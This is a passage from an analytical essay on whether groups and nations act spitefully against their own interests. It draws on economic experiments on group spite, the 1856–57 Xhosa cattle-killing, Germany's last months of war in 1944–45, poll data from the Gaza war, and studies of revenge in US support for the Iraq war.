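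The students said what they would do in each of two cases, depending on whether the other side had destroyed their money or left it alone. The second case is the more telling one, because there is no injury to avenge or attack to fear, and destroying the money creates inequality instead of reducing it. The researchers compared four ways of making the decision:

| How the students decided | Share who harmed someone who had left their money alone |
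|---|---|
| Alone | 4% |
| In a group of three strangers, with one member's secret choice picked at random to count for all | 13% |
| In the same way, but with the other two members watching | 7% |
| Together, after up to four minutes of discussion | 2% |

Bauer and colleagues attribute the rise from 4 to 13 per cent to diffused responsibility. Students can feel less guilty when they don't know whether their own choice was the one that counted. The researchers also checked several other explanations. Students in the hidden groups weren't trying to please the other two members, since 46 per cent expected both to be harmless and only 7 per cent expected both to be destructive. Group loyalty is also an unlikely cause, because the increase was smaller when the members sat together and knew who was in the group.

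The possibility that harm felt cheaper is harder to rule out. Each student in the hidden groups had only a one-in-three chance of paying the 50 cents, so anyone who enjoyed making the nasty choice could make it at a lower expected cost. Students in the watched groups had the same chance of paying and chose harm only slightly more often than students on their own, but being watched may have held them back.

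The researchers repeated the comparison between deciding alone and in a hidden group in an online study of 4,243 Slovak adults, using smaller sums. Of those deciding alone, 13 per cent harmed a harmless stranger, compared with 21 per cent of those in groups, and the increase was similar across most age, income and political groups. This result is a little less secure because a survey company recruited the two sets of people separately instead of assigning them at random. Earlier pilot studies with teenagers in Slovakia and Uganda also found more destructive choices in groups.

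In a third experiment, adults could also pay to increase the stranger's money, and the stranger could do nothing to them. Only 3.3 per cent chose harm when deciding alone and 5.2 per cent in a hidden group, a difference that is only just statistically significant. When harm was free, the researchers found no clear effect of the group. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the usual game exaggerates nastiness because harm is the only action players can take. But when they tried a version with a passive stranger and no option to give, only 4 per cent of people deciding alone chose harm. This suggests that it mattered more whether the stranger could have attacked them. Many people seem to treat someone who might have harmed them as an opponent, even after learning that he didn't.

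Groups that talked were the least destructive. In the few cases where two or more of the three members had privately favoured harm, 89 per cent of the groups still decided against it after talking. But in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by taking money from someone who has cooperated, 46 per cent of students took it when deciding secretly in a group, and 55 per cent of groups took it after a discussion. Talking made the students better at looking after their own earnings, which helped strangers only when harming them cost money. A cabinet discussion is more like the groups that talked, and a secret ballot is more like the groups whose members decided secretly, although neither the students nor the adults had any history with the people they could harm.

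Spite can also make more sense for a group than for a person for an arithmetical reason. Suppose that *n* equally rich players compete, and only each player's share of the total money matters. A player who pays *c* to destroy *h* of one rival's money gets a larger share only if *h* is more than (*n* − 1) × *c*. The other rivals lose nothing, and they gain on the attacker, who has paid for the attack. In the Slovak student experiment, where 50 cents destroyed €5, an attack would increase the attacker's share only if there were fewer than eleven players.

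If 40 players have €10 each and one pays 50 cents to destroy €5 of another's money, the attacker's share of the total falls from 2.5 to about 2.4 per cent. If the players instead form two teams of 20, and everyone on one team pays for the same attack on the other team, the attackers are left with €190 and their rivals with €100. The attacking team is €10 poorer, but its share has risen from half to nearly two-thirds. That would put it in a better position for the next fight, and over generations this might favour groups that can get their members to pay for attacks. If both teams attack, however, each ends up with €90 of its original €200, and neither gains on the other.

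The calculation shows when an attack would be profitable, but it also gives each member a reason to let the other 19 pay. Most people in these experiments probably weren't making such a calculation. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) tested whether people want to hurt a rival group when they don't have to. Players could give money to a pool that helped their own team, or to one that helped it equally and also took money from the other team. Most of what they gave went to the harmless pool. In many real conflicts, people can help their own side only by hurting the other, so an observer can easily mistake loyalty for hatred.

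Unlike ethnic and political divisions, an arbitrary label does not seem to be enough to make people hate outsiders. Simunovic and colleagues put players into arbitrary groups and found that they attacked outsiders no more often than members of their own group. In a 2018 study that Jeon and Mago describe, Bauer and others let teenagers in eastern Slovakia destroy money belonging to someone from either their own ethnic group or the Roma minority. After seeing their peers destroy money, the teenagers were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim was Roma. When their peers left the money alone, they treated Roma and non-Roma almost the same.

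## Two peoples that brought ruin on themselves: the Xhosa in 1856–57 and Germany in 1944–45

Historians have to work out from records what people believed, who gave the orders and what happened to those who refused, because they can't rerun a war with one motive removed, as experimenters can with a game. In two well-documented cases, a people seems at first to have chosen ruin. In 1856 and 1857 most of the Xhosa, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, killed their cattle and stopped planting because of a prophecy, and tens of thousands of them starved. Between July 1944 and May 1945 Germany kept fighting a war it had already lost, which did enormous harm to its own people.

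### Tuchman's test for folly

Barbara Tuchman, a popular American historian, wrote *The March of Folly* (1984) about governments that harm the people they govern. Naked Capitalism's *A Review of Barbara Tuchman's "The March of Folly"* (2022) quotes her definition of folly as "policy contrary to the self-interest of the constituency or state involved", where self-interest means whatever adds to the welfare or advantage of the governed. She also required that people saw at the time that the policy was harmful, that a workable alternative existed, and that a group pursued the policy for longer than one ruler's career. Time's *The March of Folly* notes that she waived the last condition for the brief episode of the Trojan horse.

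Her main examples were the Renaissance popes, the British ministers who lost America, and the United States in Vietnam. She thought folly was "unrelated to type of regime" (quoted in Stabenow 2019, *Barbara Tuchman on Folly*). In its review of *The March of Folly*, Kirkus Reviews complained that tracing one idea through a set of examples played to her weaknesses as a historian. The complaint partly applies to any test of this kind, because governments can meet the same conditions for quite different reasons.

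The cattle-killing and Germany's last ten months of war both did terrible harm to the people who took part. Both had critics at the time and obvious alternatives, since the Xhosa could have kept their cattle and Germany could have surrendered. Neither lasted longer than one ruler's career. The cattle-killing was over in thirteen months, but it counts as the policy of a group because the Xhosa had many chiefs with a good deal of independence. Germany is a weaker example of group policy, because it had a single ruler until 30 April 1945 and surrendered about a week after he died.

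Tuchman's test leaves out motives and requires only that somebody foresaw the harm. Most of the Xhosa who foresaw it tried to keep out of the cattle-killing, while most of those who took part expected to be better off. In Germany, by the spring of 1945, a great many of those still fighting knew the war was lost.

### The prophecy and the famine

The Xhosa had been losing land to the British Cape Colony for decades. In 1847 Britain annexed about half of their country as British Kaffraria, and in the war of 1850–53 its troops burned crops and seized cattle wherever they could find them. Then a ship brought lungsickness, an incurable cattle disease, to southern Africa. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) estimates that the disease killed as many as 100,000 Xhosa cattle. Several prophets soon urged people to kill the rest. Rumours had arrived that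 Russia was beating Britain in the Crimea, and some prophets said the Russians were dead Xhosa warriors coming home to help.

The most important prophet was Nongqawuse, a girl of about sixteen. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) relies on an account that the Xhosa writer William Gqoba published in 1888. Nongqawuse and a younger girl were guarding the fields against birds when two men appeared and gave the names of people who had died long ago. The men told the girls that witchcraft had defiled the herds, and that if people killed all their cattle, the whole nation would rise from the dead. People were also to stop planting, dig large new grain pits and build new houses and cattle-folds. Believers came to expect new herds free of disease, an end to every kind of want, youth for the old and sight for the blind.

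King Sarhili had little formal power over the other chiefs but great moral authority, and he supported the orders. The dead did not rise in August 1856, the first date Nongqawuse set, or on later dates in November, January and February. Each time, she and her uncle Mhlakaza could blame the people who had kept their cattle, and the believers killed more of the animals. By May 1857, when the last hopes failed, there was very little left to eat.

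Peires estimates that the Xhosa slaughtered about 400,000 cattle, that 40,000 people starved to death and that at least another 40,000 left home to look for food. South African History Online's *Sir George Grey* gives a lower figure of about 30,000 deaths. According to Maylam's review of Peires's book *The Dead Will Arise* (1989), the population of British Kaffraria fell from 105,000 to 37,500 during 1857 through death and migration.

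Peires estimated indirectly that about 85 per cent of adult men obeyed. Colonial population returns for the seven chiefdoms where the movement was strongest showed that only about 17 per cent of the men were still there in December 1857, and he assumed that the missing men had been believers. Some believers must have managed to stay, as he says, and some unbelievers may have gone hungry and left. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher or lower, but it was clearly a large majority.

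### Who refused to kill

Every household had to choose between two sides, the *amathamba*, or "soft" ones, who believed the prophecies, and the *amagogotya*, or "hard" ones, who did not. Peires looked for what divided them. Hatred of the colony doesn't explain it, because several men who had fought the British fiercely in the last war refused to kill their cattle, while Chief Phatho, a faithful British ally, became a strong believer. Religion doesn't explain it either, because the prophecies borrowed the idea of a general resurrection from Christian missionaries, and many unbelievers still trusted diviners. Women mostly supported killing the cattle. Chief Sandile's widowed mother told him that it was all very well for him, with his wives and children, but that she was alone.

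Peires eventually explained the split between the "soft" believers and the "hard" unbelievers by wealth and outlook. Being soft meant putting the community before oneself. The hard party included many rich men who had started selling meat and grain that by custom they should have shared, and believers accused them of holding back the resurrection for everyone. Smith, an unbeliever whose father was a believing chief, heard people say that he was killing his father by refusing to kill his cattle. "I would kill him before I would kill my cattle", he said. If Peires is right, the people who ruined themselves were, on the whole, the more public-spirited ones, and they saw the unbelievers much as players in a public goods game see a free rider.

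Bradford and Qotole, in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*, derive the name *amagogotya* from *igogo*, a kind of seer. They interpret the "hard" ones as people who would not believe or obey a seer, some because they had learned to distrust all seers. If they are right, the name is poor evidence that the *amagogotya* were selfish, though this wouldn't affect Peires's finding that many of them were rich.

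Some people killed their cattle without believing the prophets. Gqoba wrote that relatives threatened them with spears, and believers tried to destroy unbelievers' herds and gardens. Gxabagxaba, one of Sarhili's wealthy councillors, said he was killing his cattle because his chief had ordered it, not because he believed the prophets. He went mad and died soon afterwards. Followers also pressured chiefs. Chief Kama, a Christian who opposed the movement, lost most of his people to a nephew who supported it.

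### Disease, conquest and sincere belief

Lungsickness made obeying the orders to kill cattle seem a smaller sacrifice. Phatho lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle to the disease. An owner of ten who expected it to kill eight would be giving up only two by slaughtering them all. If he waited until they fell ill, he could not eat the meat or legally sell the hides. Two chiefs' choices also fit this explanation. The disease never reached the herds of Chief Anta, who refused to take part at all. Chief Feni opposed the killing until April 1857, when his own cattle fell ill, and then began to slaughter them even though the prophecies had plainly failed.

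Peires concludes that lungsickness was necessary but not sufficient to cause the movement. The Mfengu, African allies of the colony, reported losing 90 per cent or more of their cattle, but almost all Mfengu refused to kill the rest. Bradford and Qotole doubt that the disease mattered even this much, because Gqoba and the people who argued with him in print hardly mentioned it. But that debate took place about thirty years after the movement. Either way, a cattle disease could not explain why people stopped planting corn.

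Colonial pressure may explain why so many Xhosa were ready to listen. They had lost a war, many had to work on settlers' farms, and the new governor, Sir George Grey, was sending magistrates to take over the chiefs' powers. But the chiefdoms that had lost the most land were not the quickest to kill their cattle. Sarhili, Phatho and another leading believer, Chief Mhala, had lost no land in the last war.

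Colonial officials claimed that the chiefs had planned the famine to drive their people to war. Many Xhosa came to believe that Grey had tricked their ancestors. Peires, in *The Late Great Plot* (1985), rejects the first claim and finds no evidence for the second. But Grey ruthlessly exploited the disaster. Bradford and Qotole describe how the authorities took most of the Xhosa's country on the false ground that the believers had wanted war. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, records that Grey set up relief schemes but also moved some 30,000 refugees to the west of the colony and settled white farmers on the "empty" land.

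The Xhosa destroyed their own food, but they didn't choose to lose their country. Calling the disaster a "national suicide", as older accounts did, treats Grey's decisions as theirs. Sirayi (1991), in *The African perspective of the 1856/1857 cattle-killing movement*, objects that nearly all white writers' theories place the root cause with the Xhosa. Peires himself now lays the blame squarely on the colonists, and on Grey in particular, according to Kros (2022), in *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life*. Kros also describes how South African schools under apartheid taught the story to portray black people left to themselves as gullible and foolish. In 2021 a government minister was still using the story against opponents of a search for oil off the Eastern Cape coast.

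The best evidence that most believers were sincere is how they prepared. Phatho's men would not plant that spring, but they bought new spades and hoes to use when the good time came. People dug grain pits as ordered. Even the British government described the motive as hope of gain. According to Hansard, the record of Britain's parliamentary debates, the colonial secretary told the Commons in December 1857 that people had expected better cattle and more fertile land.

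A few people also got the chance to change their minds. Mjuza, the son of a famous prophet, believed his father would come back from the dead, and he planned to lead the Russians. He went to see Nongqawuse expecting to believe her, decided she was a fraud and became one of her most effective opponents. He still had good reason to hate the British, who had shot him in the stomach in the last war. His behaviour changed with his beliefs about Nongqawuse, just as the man who trusted his electric heaters would behave differently if somebody showed him the right figures.

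Other believers were harder to correct. Whenever a prophesied date passed without result, they explained the failure in a way that required killing more cattle. The self-correction Socrates had in mind requires people to accept evidence when it appears, but most of the Xhosa were already starving by the time they accepted it.

The movement also contained some hostility towards whites. Early prophecies said they would be swept into the sea, though Peires thinks this was mainly a way of dealing with people who had no place in the Xhosa account of creation. After the first disappointment, some believers invited whites to kill their own cattle and be saved, but the believers soon decided that whites could not be saved because they had killed the son of God. A wish for revenge can't explain the new houses and grain pits. The believers were trying to get back their dead, their health and their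 herds, which is a clear sign that they wanted to thrive.

### Why Germany fought on

Few Germans in 1945 still took seriously their government's talk of miracle weapons and a coming quarrel among the Allies, so they had nothing like Nongqawuse's promise to believe in. Nearly 2.5 million of the 5.5 million German troops killed in the war died in its last ten months, according to The National's *The end those most loyal to Hitler doomed Germany*. That is about 45 per cent of the deaths in about a seventh of the time. Dialog International's *Ian Kershaw's The End* reports that more German civilians died in those months than in all the earlier years of the war.

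The British historian Ian Kershaw asked in *The End* (2011) why Germany did not surrender sooner, as defeated countries usually do. The historian Richard J. Evans sets out the several parts of Kershaw's answer in *Into Dust*, a review for the London Review of Books.

Terror was one reason Germans kept fighting. German military courts sentenced 150 soldiers to death in the First World War, of whom 48 were executed. In the Second World War they sentenced at least 30,000 to death for desertion, defeatism and similar offences, and the army shot about 20,000. In the last months the Nazi Party used the same methods against civilians. On 3 April 1945 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered his men to shoot every male in any house that showed a white flag.

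Many soldiers were also afraid of the Soviet army, whose troops were raping and killing civilians as they advanced through eastern Germany. Some civilians thought their own side had brought this on them. A security officer heard people in Stuttgart ask whether Germans had not slaughtered Jews in their thousands and so shown the enemy what to do. A soldier who held the line in the east so that his family could escape was sacrificing his own safety for something he valued more. This motive explains much less of the fighting in the west.

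German officials kept working out of duty long after their work had become pointless. In February 1945 the finance minister proposed higher taxes on water, gas and electricity, and argued that the increases would do little harm because so many people no longer had these services. General Gotthard Heinrici, who was in charge of defending Berlin, wrote in his diary that Hitler's orders were meaningless or insane, but he thought disobeying them would be treason.

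Kershaw gives most weight to the structure of Hitler's government. Germany had no body like the Fascist Grand Council, which had deposed Mussolini in 1943, and its cabinet had not met for years. Every senior figure owed his position to Hitler personally. Army officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, and when it failed, he purged the army of anyone who might try again. After the war, some generals blamed the Allies for demanding unconditional surrender. Richard Evans calls this a flimsy excuse, since one senior general admitted that the high command had taken hardly any notice of the demand.

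### Whose wish the destruction expressed

On 19 March 1945, in what became known as the Nero order, Hitler told his commanders to destroy everything in Germany that might fall into enemy hands. He had also decided that the German people had failed the test of history and did not deserve to survive, which comes close to a vindictive preference directed at his own nation. The order alone would not prove that he wanted Germans to suffer, because armies often destroy what they leave behind.

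Very few people who received the order wanted what Hitler wanted. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, disobeyed it. By the end of March he had persuaded Hitler to put his ministry in charge of the demolitions, and he used that authority to prevent most of them. Retreating troops still blew up many bridges, but most factories and power stations escaped. Speer probably exaggerated his role at his trial in Nuremberg. Factory owners, local officials and army officers also obstructed the order, often because they hoped to go on living in Germany and expected to need the bridges, factories and power stations after the war.

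Some of the men at the top may have preferred ruin to defeat. About 10 per cent of army generals, 14 per cent of air force generals and 20 per cent of the Gauleiters, the party's regional chiefs, killed themselves. But many were facing trial for their crimes. Himmler had made sure senior officials knew about the murder of the Jews, so that they would be implicated in it. Others were more willing to sacrifice other people than to die themselves. Arthur Greiser, a Gauleiter in the east, called on everyone to fight to the last, then fled himself.

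The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the town of Ansbach, as Maclean's recounts in *Book by Ian Kershaw*. On 18 April 1945 Robert Limpert, a 19-year-old theology student, cut the telephone lines between the town's commandant and the nearest army unit, hoping to force a surrender. The commandant had him hanged in the town square, then rode away on a bicycle. The Americans entered four hours later without a shot being fired. Someone who knew only that Ansbach had not surrendered before they arrived might have thought the town was loyal to the regime.

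Evidence about opinion supports the same conclusion. In January 1945, 62 per cent of the German soldiers whom the western Allies captured and questioned still professed loyalty to Hitler. By the end of March, only 21 per cent had faith in him. Prisoners may say what their captors want to hear, but they had the same reason to do so in both months, so this can't easily explain the drop. After the fall of Cologne, a junior officer wrote in his diary that wherever he went, people wanted only "an end to the insanity".

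Desertion is harder to interpret. One estimate is that a quarter of a million soldiers deserted even before the final months. Many men therefore risked a firing squad, but roughly 18 million served in the German forces during the war, so the great majority stayed. They may have stayed out of loyalty, out of fear or because they would not leave their comrades, and we can't separate these motives by counting deserters. The executions are slightly better evidence of what the leaders believed, because the leaders would not have needed to shoot 20,000 men if they had trusted the rest to fight on willingly.

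### Whether ordinary Germans shared the motive

Other historians think Kershaw makes the population look too reluctant. Times Higher Education's *The End* says he was answering scholars who claimed that Germans willingly fought to the end because they supported the regime and its aims. Nicholas Stargardt argued in *The German War* (2015) that many people who disliked the Nazis still saw the war as the defence of their country and feared what would follow defeat. Schwarz (2011), reviewing Kershaw, lists the regime's lingering popularity among the reasons the country kept going.

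Richard Evans accepts most of Kershaw's explanation but thinks it gives too little weight to nationalism, especially among officers. Contempt for Slavs and fear of "the East" were older than the Nazi party, and officers who claimed to be protecting German civilisation often believed it. Many civilians also seem to have believed the propaganda that Jews controlled the Allied governments and wanted revenge.

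Popular support for the Nazi regime is a serious objection to seeing the Germans as a decent people held hostage. Millions had supported the regime when it was winning, and many had helped it or profited from what it did to others. Some of those who served it were plainly willing to harm others even when this could do Germany no good. In the regime's last months, guards marched prisoners away from the concentration camps so that the Allies could not free them, and shot those who fell behind. Fewer than half of the 715,000 people in the camps at the start of 1945 were alive six months later.

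But wanting to dominate or punish others is different from wanting one's own ruin, and people's support for a war they expect to win is poor evidence that they are willing to be destroyed by it, let alone that they want to be. The nationalists Richard Evans describes thought they were saving Germany. The people who feared Jewish revenge held a false and hateful belief, but if it had been true, fighting on might have protected them. By late March, only about a fifth of the captured soldiers still had faith in Hitler, and even they may have expected him to win.

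Hitler's death is the closest thing to a test of whether most Germans wanted to fight until nothing was left. If they had, they could have tried to carry on without him. His successor, Admiral Karl Dönitz, spent about a week trying to surrender to the western Allies while troops and refugees escaped from the Soviet army, and then surrendered to all the Allies. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had tried to prepare a resistance movement to harass the occupiers, but it achieved almost nothing. The test is imperfect because the Allies had already overrun most of the country and there was little left to fight with. Still, people's behaviour changed very quickly once Hitler was no longer giving orders, and the rush to the west shows that they were trying to avoid the Soviet army.

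Germany in 1945 is also a problem for tailcalled's claim that organisations made of people have to look after them. Hitler's state used up soldiers and workers faster than ever, although it needed them more desperately than before. It sent barely trained civilians into its home guard, the Volkssturm, and 175,000 of them died in the last months of the war. A ruler who expects to have no future has little reason to keep people fit to work or fight later.

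A nation's self-destruction would support the critic only if its members knew roughly what would happen and could refuse without much danger. Most Xhosa believers didn't know what would happen, and some unbelievers were forced at spear-point to kill their cattle. Most Germans knew by the end, but acting on that knowledge could get them killed, as it did Limpert. In both cases, the outward appearance of a people set on destroying itself was a poor guide to what most of them wanted.

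## Israel and Gaza: revenge, fear and public support for war

Pollsters repeatedly asked Israelis and Palestinians what they wanted during the war in Gaza, whereas nobody surveyed the Xhosa in 1857, and historians of Germany in 1945 have to rely on prisoners, diaries and police reports. Tailcalled gave Gaza as the modern example of a self-destructive, vindictive nation without saying which side was meant. The charge could fit Hamas's attack on Israel, which led to the ruin of Gaza, or Israel's war afterwards, in which Israel lost soldiers, money and allies. Either case would support Tailcalled's claim only if many people on that side wanted the other side to suffer even if this reduced their own welfare, and if that wish explained much of the fighting rather than just accompanying fear or hope of gain.

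### The war and what it cost

Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Its fighters and their allies killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day and invaded later that month. Hamas released many of the hostages during truces in November 2023 and early 2025. A third ceasefire, under a plan from US President Donald Trump, began on 10 October 2025, and the body of the last hostage was brought back to Israel in January 2026.

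People in Gaza continued to die, though in smaller numbers. *Public Opinion Poll No (97)* (2026), from the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research in Ramallah, reports that by early August 2026 Hamas had accepted a plan for the next stage that included giving up its weapons. Four in ten Palestinians expected the killings to continue anyway.

Gaza's health ministry, which is part of the Hamas government, had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of November 2025. The count does not separate fighters from civilians. Israel disputed the figures for two years, but Israeli media reported in January 2026 that the army had accepted the total. The total may well be too low. A household survey led by the economist Michael Spagat estimated about 75,000 violent deaths by early January 2025, when the ministry had counted about 46,000. The number of fighters among the dead is less certain.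 Israel put it at roughly 20,000, while an Israeli intelligence database that journalists described in August 2025 listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead.

The UN estimated that about nine in ten of Gaza's 2.1 million people had to leave their homes, and that Gaza's economy shrank by 87 per cent in two years. The World Bank, the UN and the European Union put the cost of recovery at $53 billion in February 2025, and the UN later raised this to about $70 billion. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide, which Israel denies.

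More than 450 Israeli soldiers died in the ground war in Gaza. *Psychological function in the context of protracted stress during war* reports that the government moved about 143,000 people away from the northern and southern borders in the first months. The Bank of Israel estimated in 2024 that the war would cost about 250 billion shekels, nearly $70 billion, by the end of 2025.

Gaza's losses were far greater than Israel's, but the Israeli army destroyed most of Gaza. Calling this "self-destruction" attributes Israel's decisions to Palestinians, much as talk of a Xhosa "national suicide" attributed Grey's decisions to the Xhosa. Hamas's leaders could foresee a heavy response, though, so the term fits their decision to attack better than it fits what happened to everyone else in Gaza.

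### What Palestinians told pollsters

PSR repeatedly asked people whether Hamas's decision to launch the attack was correct or incorrect. PSR's *Public Opinion Poll No (96)* (2025) gives the trend. These are the percentages who called it correct:

| Date | All | Gaza | West Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| June 2024 | 67 | 57 | 73 |
| September 2024 | 54 | 39 | 64 |
| May 2025 | 50 | 37 | 59 |
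| October 2025 | 53 | 44 | 59 |

Between March 2024 and May 2025, approval of the attack fell by 34 points in Gaza, where people were suffering most from its consequences, and by 12 points in the West Bank. Some people in Gaza approved of it again around the time of the ceasefire.

A person could call the attack correct without wanting Israelis to suffer. In the March 2024 poll, about three-quarters said the attack had brought the Palestinian cause back to the world's attention. More than nine in ten did not believe Hamas had committed atrocities against civilians, and about four in five had not seen videos of them. Those who had seen the videos were several times as likely to believe the atrocities had happened. Hamas did commit them, and some people may have found it convenient to deny this, but the widespread disbelief means that most of those who approved of the attack were not knowingly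 approving of a massacre.

Palestinians judged the attack less favourably on other questions. In Shahwan's (2025) survey of 1,188 people in Gaza, *Are All Gazans Hamas?*, 58 per cent said the losses since 7 October were not worth what the attack had achieved. In a Jerusalem Media and Communication Centre survey reported in i24NEWS's *Poll*, most Palestinians called the attack harmful to their national interests. People can consistently think that Hamas's decision was right at the time and that it turned out badly.

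Support for violence also fell as fewer Palestinians thought it worked. In the ten months to August 2026, the share who told PSR that armed struggle was the most effective way to get a state fell from 41 to 27 per cent, while the share who chose negotiations rose from 36 to 44 per cent. Over the same period, the share who thought Hamas had won the war halved to 20 per cent. Someone who wanted revenge for its own sake would have had less reason to change their mind, since violence that fails to win a state can still make an enemy suffer.

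*What Gazans Want* (Atran and Gomez, 2025) reports that 47 per cent of people surveyed in Gaza in January 2025 preferred the dissolution of Israel. This is the result that best fits a desire for revenge. Some of these respondents presumably hated Israelis, but others may mainly have wanted the land their families lost in 1948, and the question does not separate the two groups.

Support for a two-state settlement depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. In August 2026, 44 per cent of Palestinians supported "the two-state solution" in general, but 56 per cent supported a version based on the borders of 1967. For 2025, Gallup (2026) found 33 per cent support in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, while a face-to-face survey reported in The Jerusalem Post found 56 per cent in the West Bank and 64 per cent in Gaza. None of these figures is enough on its own to conclude whether Palestinians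 want peace.

### What Israelis told pollsters

For *United or Divided?*, Feinstein and Ben-David (2026) surveyed the same Jewish Israelis before the attack, in October 2023 and again that December. Nearly all supported the airstrikes on Gaza, and a solid majority supported the ground assault.

In later polls, Israelis put the hostages first. In January 2024, about half told the Israel Democracy Institute that bringing the hostages home mattered more than toppling Hamas, the war's other main aim. By the spring of 2025, about two-thirds said so. The institute's *Even on the Right, Largest Share of Israelis Support Hostage Deal* (2025) found that 64.5 per cent of Israelis were certain or thought that Israel should agree to end the war and leave Gaza in return for all the hostages. They included 62 per cent of Jews, 81 per cent of Arab citizens and half the voters of Likud, Prime Minister Benjamin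 Netanyahu's party.

About a month later, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel at War* found that 66 per cent thought it was time to end the war, up from 53 per cent a year before. The most common reason, given by half of the Jewish respondents, was the danger to the hostages. When the ceasefire came, with Hamas still armed and in control of part of Gaza, the Institute's *Flash Survey on the Agreement to End the War* (2025) found a marked improvement in the national mood. People who mainly wanted Hamas's destruction should have been disappointed. But the survey came after two years of bombing, so anyone who wanted Gaza to suffer had already seen it happen.

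Concern for Palestinians had little to do with the change. In July 2025, when famine was spreading in Gaza, 79 per cent of Jewish Israelis told the institute that reports of hunger and suffering there troubled them little or not at all. This is strong evidence against the broader claim that people value human thriving in general, but weaker evidence of vindictiveness. People who are merely indifferent to others, unlike those with a grudge, would still accept a free benefit that the others shared.

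In July 2026, only 12 per cent of Jewish Israelis believed that negotiations would lead to peace in the coming years, compared with 48 per cent of Arab citizens of Israel, according to Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026). Among Jewish Israelis, 33 per cent favoured annexing the territories and giving Palestinians limited rights, 25 per cent favoured leaving things as they are and 24 per cent favoured two states. In a Tel Aviv University survey in March, 71 per cent of Arab citizens supported two states.

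### How far to trust the answers

For the August 2026 poll in Gaza, interviewers could work only in areas without Israeli troops, so they went to shelters to interview people from the occupied areas. Many respondents had armed men from one side or the other nearby, and some will have given the answer that seemed safest.

In August 2024 the Israeli army published what it said was a captured Hamas document. According to the document, Hamas had falsified the March results, and real approval of the attack in Gaza was 31 per cent, not 71. PSR rejected the charge and says that interviewers' devices send answers straight to a server that outsiders can't reach. If the document is accurate, most Gazans never approved of the attack, and the steep fall in approval there did not happen.

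Israeli pollsters worked in easier conditions, but Arab citizens had reason to be careful in their answers, because the police had arrested some of them for posts about the war. The samples of Arab citizens are also small. The flash survey after the ceasefire interviewed 148 people in Arabic, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. These problems are too small to hide a difference like that between 12 and 48 per cent, but changes of a few points from one poll to the next mean little.

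### Anger, fear and the wish to punish

People may support a war to stop the enemy attacking again, to take revenge, or both. Feinstein and Ben-David measured people's anger at Hamas, their fear of it and how threatening they thought it was. Angrier people supported the airstrikes more. In October, more frightened people supported them less, other things being equal, as earlier research on terrorism would suggest.

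Israelis who supported the war may have wanted safety as well as revenge. People who saw Hamas as a greater threat were also angrier, and their anger accounts for part of the link between perceived threat and support for the war. Anger can make someone want both to punish and to remove a danger. Since nearly everyone supported the airstrikes, these comparisons are mostly between strong and milder supporters.

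An earlier experiment had people rate the two motives separately. In *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor (2015) asked 209 Israeli students to write about either their own death or severe pain. The students then read about a missile attack from Gaza that had killed either many Israelis or no one, and rated reasons for striking back. Some reasons were about justice or revenge, such as "An attack on Gaza would avenge the death of Israelis", and others were practical, such as restoring deterrence or reducing missile fire.

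Writing about death made students agree more with the retributive reasons, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but only if the missiles had killed people. It did not affect their agreement with the practical reasons. Hirschberger and colleagues conclude that a sense of mortal danger strengthens the desire for retribution more than it strengthens the belief that force works.

When another 205 students filled in the scale without any of these prompts, they gave the practical reasons an average of 4.96 out of 7 and the retributive ones 4.06, close to the midpoint. This suggests that danger could strengthen the desire for revenge, but that deterrence was the more popular argument to begin with. Other psychologists have also had trouble repeating experiments with reminders of death. A replication in 21 laboratories found that the reminders had no effect on how Americans judged critics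 of their country.

Hirschberger and colleagues also describe an experiment with Palestinian citizens of Israel. Reminders of death made them more supportive of violence against Israel if they had just thought about the justice of the Palestinian cause, and less supportive if they had thought about the costs and benefits of escalation. If that result holds up, it suggests that what people have been thinking about can move them towards revenge or away from it.

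### Revenge against a country that had not attacked

In Israel a wish for revenge is hard to separate from a wish for safety, because both point at the same enemy. They came apart in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had nothing to do with those attacks, so an American who knew this had nothing to avenge by invading it. Liberman and Skitka (2017), in *Revenge in US Public Support for War Against Iraq*, used this to get a cleaner measure of revenge:

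1. One survey asked people how far going to war with Iraq would satisfy their moral outrage about the attacks, their "desire to hurt those responsible" and their "need for vengeance".
2. A separate survey, which many of the same people had taken, asked whether they thought Iraq had been involved.
3. Liberman and Skitka then compared people's support for the war while holding constant their politics and how they saw its costs and its benefits for American security.

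People who wrongly blamed Iraq for the 9/11 attacks were more likely to expect the war to satisfy their desire for revenge, and those who expected this supported the war more. Better information might have corrected this mistaken belief. But Liberman's *After 9/11, America was Out Looking for a Fight*, in The National Interest, reports that most of those who said there was "no connection at all" between Iraq and the attacks also expected the invasion to satisfy their desire for revenge to some degree. Among them, too, the desire for revenge went with greater support for the war.

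Outrage was also more common than fear. Just after the attacks, 70 per cent of Americans reported strong outrage and 41 per cent strong fear. Four months later, about half were still outraged but only 15 per cent were still very afraid. *Vicarious Retribution in U.S. Public Support for War against Iraq* (Liberman and Skitka, 2018) found that anger increased belligerence towards Iraq most among people who thought of Arabs and Muslims as all alike.

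Liberman and Skitka say that revenge appreciably affected support for the Iraq war, and opinion polls put a rough limit on its early effect. Support for sending troops to remove Saddam Hussein had been around 50 per cent for a decade and was above 70 per cent by November 2001, before President Bush had made his case. Anger, fear and everything else about the September 11 attacks had therefore added about 20 points by then, and revenge can account for only part of that. Revenge could still have decided whether a majority supported the war.

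This evidence comes from surveys, and people who already wanted the war may have agreed with every reason given for it. Other work listed in Liberman's *Publications* partly eases this concern, because it found that anger and a desire for revenge soon after the attacks predicted support for the war more than a year later.

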